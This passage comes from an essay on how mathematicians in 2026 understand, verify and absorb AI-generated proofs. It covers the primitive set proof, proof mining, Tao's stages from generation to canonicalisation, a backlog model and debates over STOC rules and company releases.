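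The proof uses lists such as 12, 4, 2, 1, in which each number divides the one before it. A primitive set contains at most one number from any such list. If the list is made by dividing at random, the probabilities that it includes each member of a primitive set therefore add up to at most 1. The same is true of a list built upwards by random multiplication. The conjecture follows if a random process of this kind reaches every large n with a probability of about 1/(n log n).

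Earlier researchers had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. When run upwards, this process reaches some numbers too rarely, by a factor of up to about 1.78. The AI's proof in effect divides n by a random prime power, choosing each prime power pᵏ that divides n with probability log p/log n. It divides 12 by 2 or by 4 with probability 0.28 each and by 3 with probability 0.44. These probabilities add up to 1 because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. The new process usually favours large primes but does not always choose the largest, and the shortfall disappears.

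In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao said that people had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Nature, citing online commenters, reports that earlier attempts began by restating the problem in terms of probability, while GPT worked in the original terms. GPT's solution still contained a link to probability, which people then made explicit.

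Within a few weeks, Alexeev, Barreto and six colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, recast the AI's method as a theory of random chains in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026). The theory settles two 1966 conjectures and a corrected version of a third that specialists had regarded as a master theorem for the area. It also gives a shorter proof of a conjecture that Lichtman had proved earlier. Several people contributed pieces of the work. For example, Sawin and Kevin Barreto independently found the exact formula for a weight that the new process leaves unchanged.

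The machine found the decisive change of weights, and people developed most of the general theory, with varying amounts of help from AI. In a 4 May post about the paper, which was then unfinished, Tao wrote that proving and checking were extremely rapid, while placing the arguments in context was slower and needed experts.

### Reading code and asking for explanations

People can also find ideas in machine output that they weren't looking for. In October 2025 five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to look for certain extreme patterns in the ways a deck of cards can be shuffled. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it wrote about 50 lines of code overnight. Jordan Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. The group read the short version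 and found that the patterns formed high-dimensional cubes, a structure that people had overlooked for some 50 years. They published the finding in January 2026.

A Google model proved a simpler version of a result that Ravi Vakil and two colleagues wanted, and the proof was clear enough to follow line by line. Its structure showed them how a much more general argument should go. They sketched that argument themselves and asked the model to fill in the details.

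People can rearrange a formal proof without fear of breaking it, because the checker rejects any mistake. They start from a file that Lean accepts, look for repeated or disguised arguments, turn these into general lemmas and run the checker again. The lemmas can then go into a shared library. They hope to catch cases like Tao's example of a GPT proof that used Mertens's theorem without naming it, where a reader who recognises the theorem can replace a page with a citation.

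The unit distance proof shows how much the organisation of a formal proof can vary. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an automated system that formalised it in 14,831 lines of Lean. Another system's formalisation took roughly 33,000, and both assume the same two older theorems. The shorter file may be easier to maintain, but most people would read the nine mathematicians' few pages instead. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) distinguish independently reconstructing a formal file's argument, which requires somebody to understand it, from merely rebuilding the file.

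A quicker method is to ask a model what a proof does. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports that in July a GPT-5.5 Pro agent disproved the conjecture on its own. The author used models to help understand the agent's proofs and then verified everything independently. Independent verification is essential because a fluent explanation can be wrong even when the proof is right, as Wolfram found. A useful check is to turn the explanation into a prediction. If, according to the explanation, a hypothesis matters only in one lemma, a reader can delete that hypothesis from the formal file and see which steps fail.

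### Proof mining

The logician Ulrich Kohlenbach turned Kreisel's question of what we learn from a proof, beyond the truth of its theorem, into a systematic method called proof mining. It starts with a proof that something exists, often one that gives no hint of how large it is or where to find it. The miner rewrites each step to include explicit numerical information. Where a step shows that some number exists, the rewritten step gives a way to bound that number from the data available so far. The result is an explicit bound and often a list of the assumptions that the proof really used.

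A simple example is the theorem that a sequence of numbers which never increases and stays between 0 and 1 must approach a limit. No bound on how long this takes works for every such sequence, because one might stay at 1 for a billion terms and then drop. But there is a bound on how soon the sequence must have a long stretch, say 1,000 steps, over which it changes by at most 0.1. If it dropped by more than 0.1 in each of the first ten blocks of 1,000 steps, the total drop would exceed 1, which is impossible. Such a stretch must therefore begin by term 9,000, whatever the sequence.

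Kohlenbach proved general theorems guaranteeing that a bound of this sort can be extracted from any proof in certain large classes of proofs in analysis. He and others have applied them to many results on how repeated processes converge. Some theorems have no such bound, so the miner may have to weaken the theorem first, as in the example. The bounds can also be astronomically large. A bound doesn't by itself explain why a theorem is true, though seeing what the bound depends on may suggest an explanation.

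Sawin did something similar by hand when he replaced OpenAI's "some c above zero" with the explicit value 0.014114. A machine proof in Lean need not contain a usable bound to mine, even though every step is explicit and the file passes the checker. Lean authors freely use the axiom of choice, which lets them assert that objects exist without showing how to find them.

### Recognising one's own trick

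On 8 October 2026, two days after OpenAI released its solutions to 372 problems, the mathematician Roman Sauer wrote about them in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He has a favourite trick from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. It replaces a manifold, a space that looks like ordinary space close up, with a different object made of layers. He had used it in a paper on curvature with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in a later paper. He was stunned to find the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which in his view "could not be farther apart".

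This is the pattern-matching that Letovsky describes, and the pattern came from Sauer's own work. He recognised the technique almost at once, although it had not been used on those two problems before. Somebody who had never read his papers might have needed weeks. His report is a first reaction, so it shows that he recognised the method, not that the solutions are correct. It also shows why citations matter, since a reader who doesn't know where an idea came from loses the easiest way to learn it. Wood complained that the AI had not properly referenced closely related earlier work in the unit distance proof.

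Prepared readers also helped with the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Physical Superintelligence's system proved in the autumn of 2026. Aaronson has reported that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. In 2009, he and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a low-degree polynomial of yes-or-no inputs always gives a value between 0 and 1, and that value varies appreciably, then at least one input must have a noticeable effect on it, however many inputs there are.

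Specialists already knew how they would use a proof that an influential input bit always exists. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, look for the next one, and continue until the remaining bits hardly matter. On most inputs it therefore needs only modestly more reads than the quantum computer. The specialists still had to learn from the machine's proof why an influential bit always exists. But they had been thinking about the question for years, and Aaronson had several weeks with the proof before the public saw it.

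### Why these cases may mislead

Nearly all these successes involved short arguments or famous problems, and the readers included some of the best mathematicians alive. Sawin, Bloom and Tao each worked on more than one of the successes. Wang remarked that if the digested unit distance proof had been a bit longer, people might have been less willing to check the details.

Most of the examples are also constructions. A counterexample gives people an object to examine, and they can ask what makes it work. Gowers first misheard the unit distance news as a proof of the conjecture and was relieved to learn that it had been disproved, because he could more easily imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things. Only about a fifth of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples. Most of the rest are proofs, and it may be harder to draw ideas out of those.

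Authors also tend to publish what worked. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) had models attack open questions about infinite-dimensional spaces. Their paper, *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, presents five results that people had checked and edited, and they state that they chose which outputs to promote. People who spend a month on a machine proof and learn nothing from it have little reason to write a paper about it. Wolfram's account of his unexplained axiom is a rare exception.

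Henry Wilton, a group theorist, gave a less cheerful account than Sauer's on the same page. He cared a lot about more than a dozen of the problems OpenAI had solved. At a glance, the write-ups seemed to him to "vary wildly in quality", and he expected checking and digesting them to take months. A fairer test of these methods would give each of a random sample of machine proofs to specialists for a fixed number of weeks, then ask them what they could explain.

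## Whether explanation can keep pace with proof

Henry Wilton expected to spend months on the dozen or so papers he cared about in OpenAI's October release. If another release of the same size had come out during that time, he would have fallen behind, even if he could have understood every paper given enough time. A field's understanding can therefore fall behind when proofs arrive too fast, even if each one can be explained.

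Collas draws this lesson from foliations, which people abandoned in the 1970s while Thurston was proving theorems in the subject. No computer was involved, so he concludes that "it is a rate problem before it is a machine problem".

### From a generated proof to a textbook

In August 2026 Tao tried to work out what mathematicians want when they solve problems. He stated a goal, asked how people could meet it and still be disappointed, and then corrected it. This gave him five stages:

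1. **Generation.** Somebody produces a proof. If this were the only goal, people would produce a great many wrong proofs. Tao remarks that every mathematician with a public email address already receives supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.
2. **Verification.** Somebody, or a program such as Lean, confirms that the proof is correct. The proof may still be one that nobody understands, including the person who prompted the AI. When Tao wrote, the Erdős problems website already had dozens of AI-generated proofs. For many of them no expert had volunteered to vouch, and some of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to.
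3. **Exposition.** Somebody writes the proof up so that others can follow it.
4. **Digestion.** Other mathematicians accept the result and use its ideas in their own work. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, but they cannot do this stage for their readers.
5. **Canonicalisation.** The result enters the textbooks, in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

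Tao considers the last stage the slowest and the most valuable. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* reports that, in the talk on which he based the essay, he said engineers and physicists who need a piece of mathematics want the textbook and won't search the latest research journals. AI companies benefit too, because they train their models on theories that people spent centuries putting in order.

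Tao expects "proof indigestion", in which proofs pile up between one stage of work and the next. AI may generate proofs faster than anyone can verify them, or verify them faster than anyone can write them up. Well-written proofs may overwhelm the volunteers who referee for journals, and even published ones may be too numerous for people to work into the theory of a field. Speeding up one stage shifts the backlog to the next. With the Riemann proof, for example, Lean shifted the delay from verification to exposition. Tao adds that the literature was already growing and referees were already overworked before modern AI. But journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when proofs were scarce, and he expects them to cope badly with an abundance.

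### A backlog model

Suppose that after settling the round-trip conjecture, AI systems go on to prove 100 theorems about balanced networks a year. The subfield has 40 specialists, and each can spend a quarter of her working time explaining machine proofs. If explaining one proof takes three months of one person's work, the specialists together explain 40 a year. The backlog of unexplained proofs grows by 60 a year and reaches 300 after five years. If the specialists took the proofs in order, a new one would at that point wait seven and a half years.

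More generally, if N specialists spend a share s of their time on explanation, and explaining one proof takes m months of full-time work, they can explain E = 12Ns/m proofs a year. If A proofs arrive each year and A is larger than E, the backlog after t years is (A − E)t. The table varies the example's numbers, all of which are invented.

| Scenario | Proofs to explain each year | Proofs the specialists can explain | Backlog after 5 years |
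|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 100 | 40 | 300 |
| Specialists spend half their time explaining | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Specialists explain only the 30 most interesting proofs | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Companies release half as many proofs | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| AI halves the time each explanation takes | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| AI halves that time, and the number of proofs doubles | 200 | 80 | 600 |

In every row, one person could explain any given proof in three months or less, so the backlog comes entirely from the rate at which proofs are produced.

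A backlog of correct theorems becomes harmful when it takes time or people away from the rest of the field. Otherwise, a specialist can ignore 300 unexplained proofs as easily as one. Referees who have to judge twice as many papers have half as much time for each, including the papers whose authors understand them well. Specialists may also leave. Suppose that 40 proofs arrive each year and 40 specialists can explain one each, but a tenth of the remaining specialists quit at the end of every year. After five years they have explained about 164 of the 200 proofs, and the backlog of 36 is growing faster each year.

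The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every proof as a separate job when one idea can explain several results. Once people understood why number systems of high degree help with the unit distance problem, they applied these systems to other problems within days. If the 100 new theorems in a year rely on only 20 new ideas, 40 specialists can probably keep up. The number of new ideas in a batch of machine proofs therefore matters more than the number of theorems, but ideas are much harder to count.

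### How fast results arrived in 2026

The best measure of how fast prominent open problems are being resolved comes from the blogger djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), which ranks problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. A full year at the new pace would resolve 64, or 16 times the record. At that pace the remaining 68 problems would last only about a year, although they may well be harder than those already resolved.

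People may find counterexamples easier to learn from than proofs. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release included solutions to 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. They estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that rate, all 372 results would have cost $37,000 to $372,000, not counting failed attempts or training the model. The zeta function theorem probably cost much more than the average. If each result took three months to explain, as in the worked example, explaining them all would take one person 93 years.

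Papers are arriving faster too. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that by August, submissions to the preprint server arXiv had doubled in some areas in less than a year, though the value of the extra papers was hard to measure. In theoretical computer science, one annual conference received 50% more submissions than the year before and another 66% more. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more if it did nothing to limit them. It set limits, but STOC's public list still shows 1,665. With 99 committee members, that is about 17 papers each, compared with 8 each for 800 submissions, even if only one member reads each paper.

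These numbers measure how fast results and papers arrive, including many papers that people wrote and understood. Nobody seems to have counted how many machine proofs people have explained, so although the arrival rate has jumped, we can't tell how large the backlog of unexplained proofs is.

### Rewarding explanation as well as proof

In the worked example, the backlog shrinks if specialists spend more time on explanation, and they might do so if it helped their careers. Tao wants mathematicians to care less about who was first to prove something, and to give more credit for exposition, refereeing and getting results into textbooks. A young specialist might then keep working on the round-trip conjecture even after a machine had proved it.

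Litt thinks the problem is more basic than credit for one kind of paper. He says mathematicians disagree about their goals but have measured nearly everything by theorems proved. He points out that a computer could prove theorems forever by applying the rules of logic to the axioms, and could settle "open problems" by first conjecturing every possible statement in alphabetical order, but nobody wants that. His own goals are to produce and understand good mathematics and to produce good mathematicians, and he includes teaching the general public. He cares less about preserving journals and peer review than about learning seminars, chance conversations and students who knock on a professor's door to talk about mathematics.

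Litt also thinks it would be unwise for universities to start rewarding exposition, building theories and asking questions because AI systems are arguably worse than people at them. Models improve much faster than universities adapt, so a department might spend five years rewriting its hiring rules to favour good exposition and then find that models write it better. He proposes instead that institutions plan for AI that is better than people at most or all of mathematics. This seems to mean rewarding a person's understanding, which she can show in a seminar, rather than the written explanation, which a model may soon be able to produce.

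The main objection to rewarding explanation is that explanations are hard to judge. A committee can easily see that somebody has proved a famous conjecture, but it needs an expert to tell whether an exposition helps. Tao quotes Goodhart's law, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target, to explain how AI has affected the use of solved problems as a measure. Explanations are vulnerable in the same way. If each one earned fixed credit, a researcher could generate dozens of fluent expositions in a week, and referees would have to read those too.

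### Choosing what is worth understanding

Specialists could also keep up by explaining only the results they care about. Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues for this kind of choice in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), a guest post on Aaronson's blog. He says mathematicians keep asking what will happen to mathematics, as though they were spectators, when they should ask what they want to happen.

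He says that for decades mathematicians could avoid deciding what mattered, because a result counted if it overcame a well-known obstacle. Machines can now overcome such obstacles on demand, so the community has to decide openly which questions deserve attention. Critics call this moving the goalposts. He accepts the charge, since he thinks moving them is part of a mathematician's job. If someone invented a way to make gold, its price would collapse, and nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating. He thinks the value of a proof has likewise always depended on what people want from it.

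Judging by headcount alone, mathematicians could explain many AI proofs. Braverman estimates that about 8,000 people do academic research in mathematics in the United States. If they divided OpenAI's October problems evenly, about 21 people would work on each. If a release of that size came every month, there would be fewer than two people per problem over a year. In practice, only a few specialists can read a given proof, so it matters which proofs they choose to explain, even at the lower rate.

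However, choosing well takes knowledge that people may lose. Collas describes research as a loop in which understanding shows people where to look, and looking gives them more understanding. He doubts that anyone who only ranks machine results, without doing research, can go on recognising the good ones. Braverman may agree, because he says a community can be a credible judge only if plenty of its members are actively doing the work. Even experts can choose badly. In 1940 G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, but governments now depend on it for cryptography. A field that explained only what it currently found interesting would leave some important ideas in the backlog. People could go back for them later, but only if somebody still had the training to read the proofs.

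The choice also needs some agreement. Gowers and the medallists disagree about whether solving problems is a goal in itself, and Braverman would let each side argue its case and leave the community to decide how to balance the two views. Small subfields already do this informally when they choose which papers to discuss in a seminar. A whole profession would find it harder, particularly if prizes and jobs depended on the result.

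### Requiring authors to show that they understand

Some people want to limit what enters the literature. Tao would let authors publish a result only if it passed his test of digestion, meaning they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it that properly credits earlier work.

STOC is testing something close to this. Its committee worried that people can now write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone studies it, and that such authors would be unable to answer basic questions at the conference. For 2027, STOC limits each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. All listed authors must be human, and they may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

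Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the main ideas, the difficulties and how the work relates to earlier results. STOC lets authors use AI to prepare their slides, but a person has to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

The rules shift work from reviewers to authors. A person can prompt a model for a paper in an afternoon, but learning the argument well enough to discuss it for half an hour takes much longer. In the backlog model, fewer proofs would arrive, and at least one person would have started to explain each one.

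But reviewers can't interrupt a recording with a question, and a model can write a script for an author to rehearse. Reviewers also don't have to watch the videos, which would run for 555 to 830 hours in total for 1,665 papers. A speaker who is nervous or working in a second language may seem to understand the subject less well than she does. Submissions have doubled despite the cap, though there might have been even more without it. The committee calls all of this an experiment, and authors will not hear its decisions until February 2027.

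Tao's rule might also have kept useful proofs out of the literature for a while. Liam Price's GPT proof about primitive sets, for example, became useful because specialists could read it and build on it. A venue can avoid this by accepting such proofs as leads, on a site like the one for Erdős problems, and publishing only those whose authors can explain them. But no journal or conference can stop a company from posting hundreds of papers on its own site.

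### Asking companies to hold back or explain more

Mathematicians at all career stages set up the Association for Human Mathematics (2026) in September to protect mathematics and the people who practise it from AI companies. Members publicly promise not to work for those companies or publish AI-generated text, and they can also promise to avoid AI in their core mathematical work. The association's *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), published the day after the release, called the release "a demonstration of power", urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and objected that nobody in mathematics had asked for the work.

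Aaronson wants mathematicians to put pressure on AI companies, but thinks it is untenable to demand that nobody use AI on open problems. He argues that nobody has shown that restraint would benefit the public and not only mathematicians' careers. He adds that mathematical problems have always been open to anyone, including a company that people dislike, and that nobody could enforce a ban because ordinary subscribers will soon have the same abilities. Litt similarly thinks that a plan for mathematics should not depend on AI's abilities disappearing.

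In *Math after AI*, published on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, replies to a critic named Weinreich, who wants "total opposition to artificial mathematics" and would have departments reserve jobs for people who avoid AI. Barak points out that Archimedes, Newton, Euler and Gauss were all deeply interested in applications. Somebody who cares about applications can't refuse a correct theorem just because a machine found it. He also wonders whether a paper counted as free of AI could cite a result that AI helped prove. If it couldn't, its author would have to avoid more of the literature each year.

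Barak's argument is stronger against a complete refusal than against asking companies to go more slowly, since few people urgently need most of these theorems. Aaronson himself knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to follow if people come to understand the ideas. But a company that slowed down by keeping finished proofs private would bring back the secrecy that left mathematicians guessing in September.

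Asking companies to publish promptly and do more of the explaining is easier to defend. AGMAI, the advisory group whose advice OpenAI said it had used, says mathematicians expect authors to understand their argument, check it themselves and take responsibility for it. They also expect mathematicians who make major advances to travel to give seminars and answer questions. Collas complained about OpenAI's ten results in August that the papers named no author whom a reader could write to or invite to a seminar. He wants every announced result to come with a named person who can answer for it.

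Companies could also release more of what they already have, and record what a model tried, and where it failed, for every problem. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI supplied its prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 problems. OpenAI has promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases.

Hiring people to explain the results would cost more. At the invented figure of three months per result, OpenAI would need 93 mathematicians for a year, which a company that trains frontier models could presumably afford. The field would still have work to do, because having 93 employees who understand the proofs doesn't mean that a community of mathematicians uses them. The company might also have to hire specialists who would otherwise explain proofs at universities.

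### Letting AI do the explaining

Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, found OpenAI's proof of it so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI. According to Aaronson, she asked OpenAI's model Astra for two numbers that measure how well one component of the construction works. The model assembled them from claims scattered throughout the paper. If AI can speed up every explanation like this, specialists may be able to explain more proofs as the number of proofs grows.

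Windows on Theory gives a historical reason to think explanation can keep pace with proof. Human brains have hardly changed since prehistory, yet undergraduates now learn relativity and quantum mechanics, which took brilliant people generations to work out. Barak credits abstract concepts, which condense a great deal of earlier work into something a student can use. He expects AI to compress its own findings in the same way. People might not follow every step of a proof, much as nobody now checks a computer's multiplication of large numbers by hand.

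Some such compression will be necessary however good the explanations are. If a field produces 100 new proofs a year and a specialist needs a week to learn each one, she would need 100 weeks to learn a single year's proofs. She can keep up only if a person or a model finds the few concepts from which most of the results follow. Finding them belongs to Tao's last stage, which he thinks AI is least able to speed up because it requires many people to deliberate and agree.

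Tao also doubts that smoother writing always helps. The AI-written proofs he had seen tended to explain trivial steps at length and new ideas only briefly. He expects models to improve, but worries that they will then make the easy and the hard steps look equally easy. Readers know to slow down when a human author makes an awkward remark or proves a lemma with unusual care. A model could presumably learn to mark the hard steps too, if its developers asked mathematicians where they had got stuck.

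Collas has a more basic objection. He regards understanding as the real product of mathematics, and thinks each person has to rebuild it by going from confusion to clarity. On this view, a machine proof leaves a field's understanding unchanged until somebody has done this. The field loses understanding if universities and governments stop paying people to do it because they can count results but not understanding. Free explanations may even speed this up, if funders conclude that nobody needs to learn what a chatbot can explain. Collas borrows the economists' term "absorptive capacity" for the ability to use knowledge produced elsewhere, which people build by doing research themselves.

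Barak and Collas are closer than they first appear. Collas thinks AI can help a student or newcomer learn a field much faster, for example by letting her find out in an afternoon that she asked the wrong question. Barak wants people to stay in mathematics for the sake of education, curiosity and human control over the future. They differ mainly over how much of the learning a person can skip. Undergraduates skip most of the history of quantum mechanics, but they still spend years on exercises, and they use textbooks by people who knew the subject far more thoroughly.

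In the backlog model, suppose that two of the three months needed to explain a proof go on untangling and writing, and one on learning the ideas. If AI takes over the untangling and writing, the 40 specialists can explain 120 proofs a year, more than the 100 that arrive. If learning takes two months instead, they can explain only 60, and the backlog keeps growing however well the AI writes. Nobody has measured this split, and it presumably varies a great deal from proof to proof. Moshkovitz saved time on the untangling, but she knew which two figures to ask for because she had spent years on the problem.
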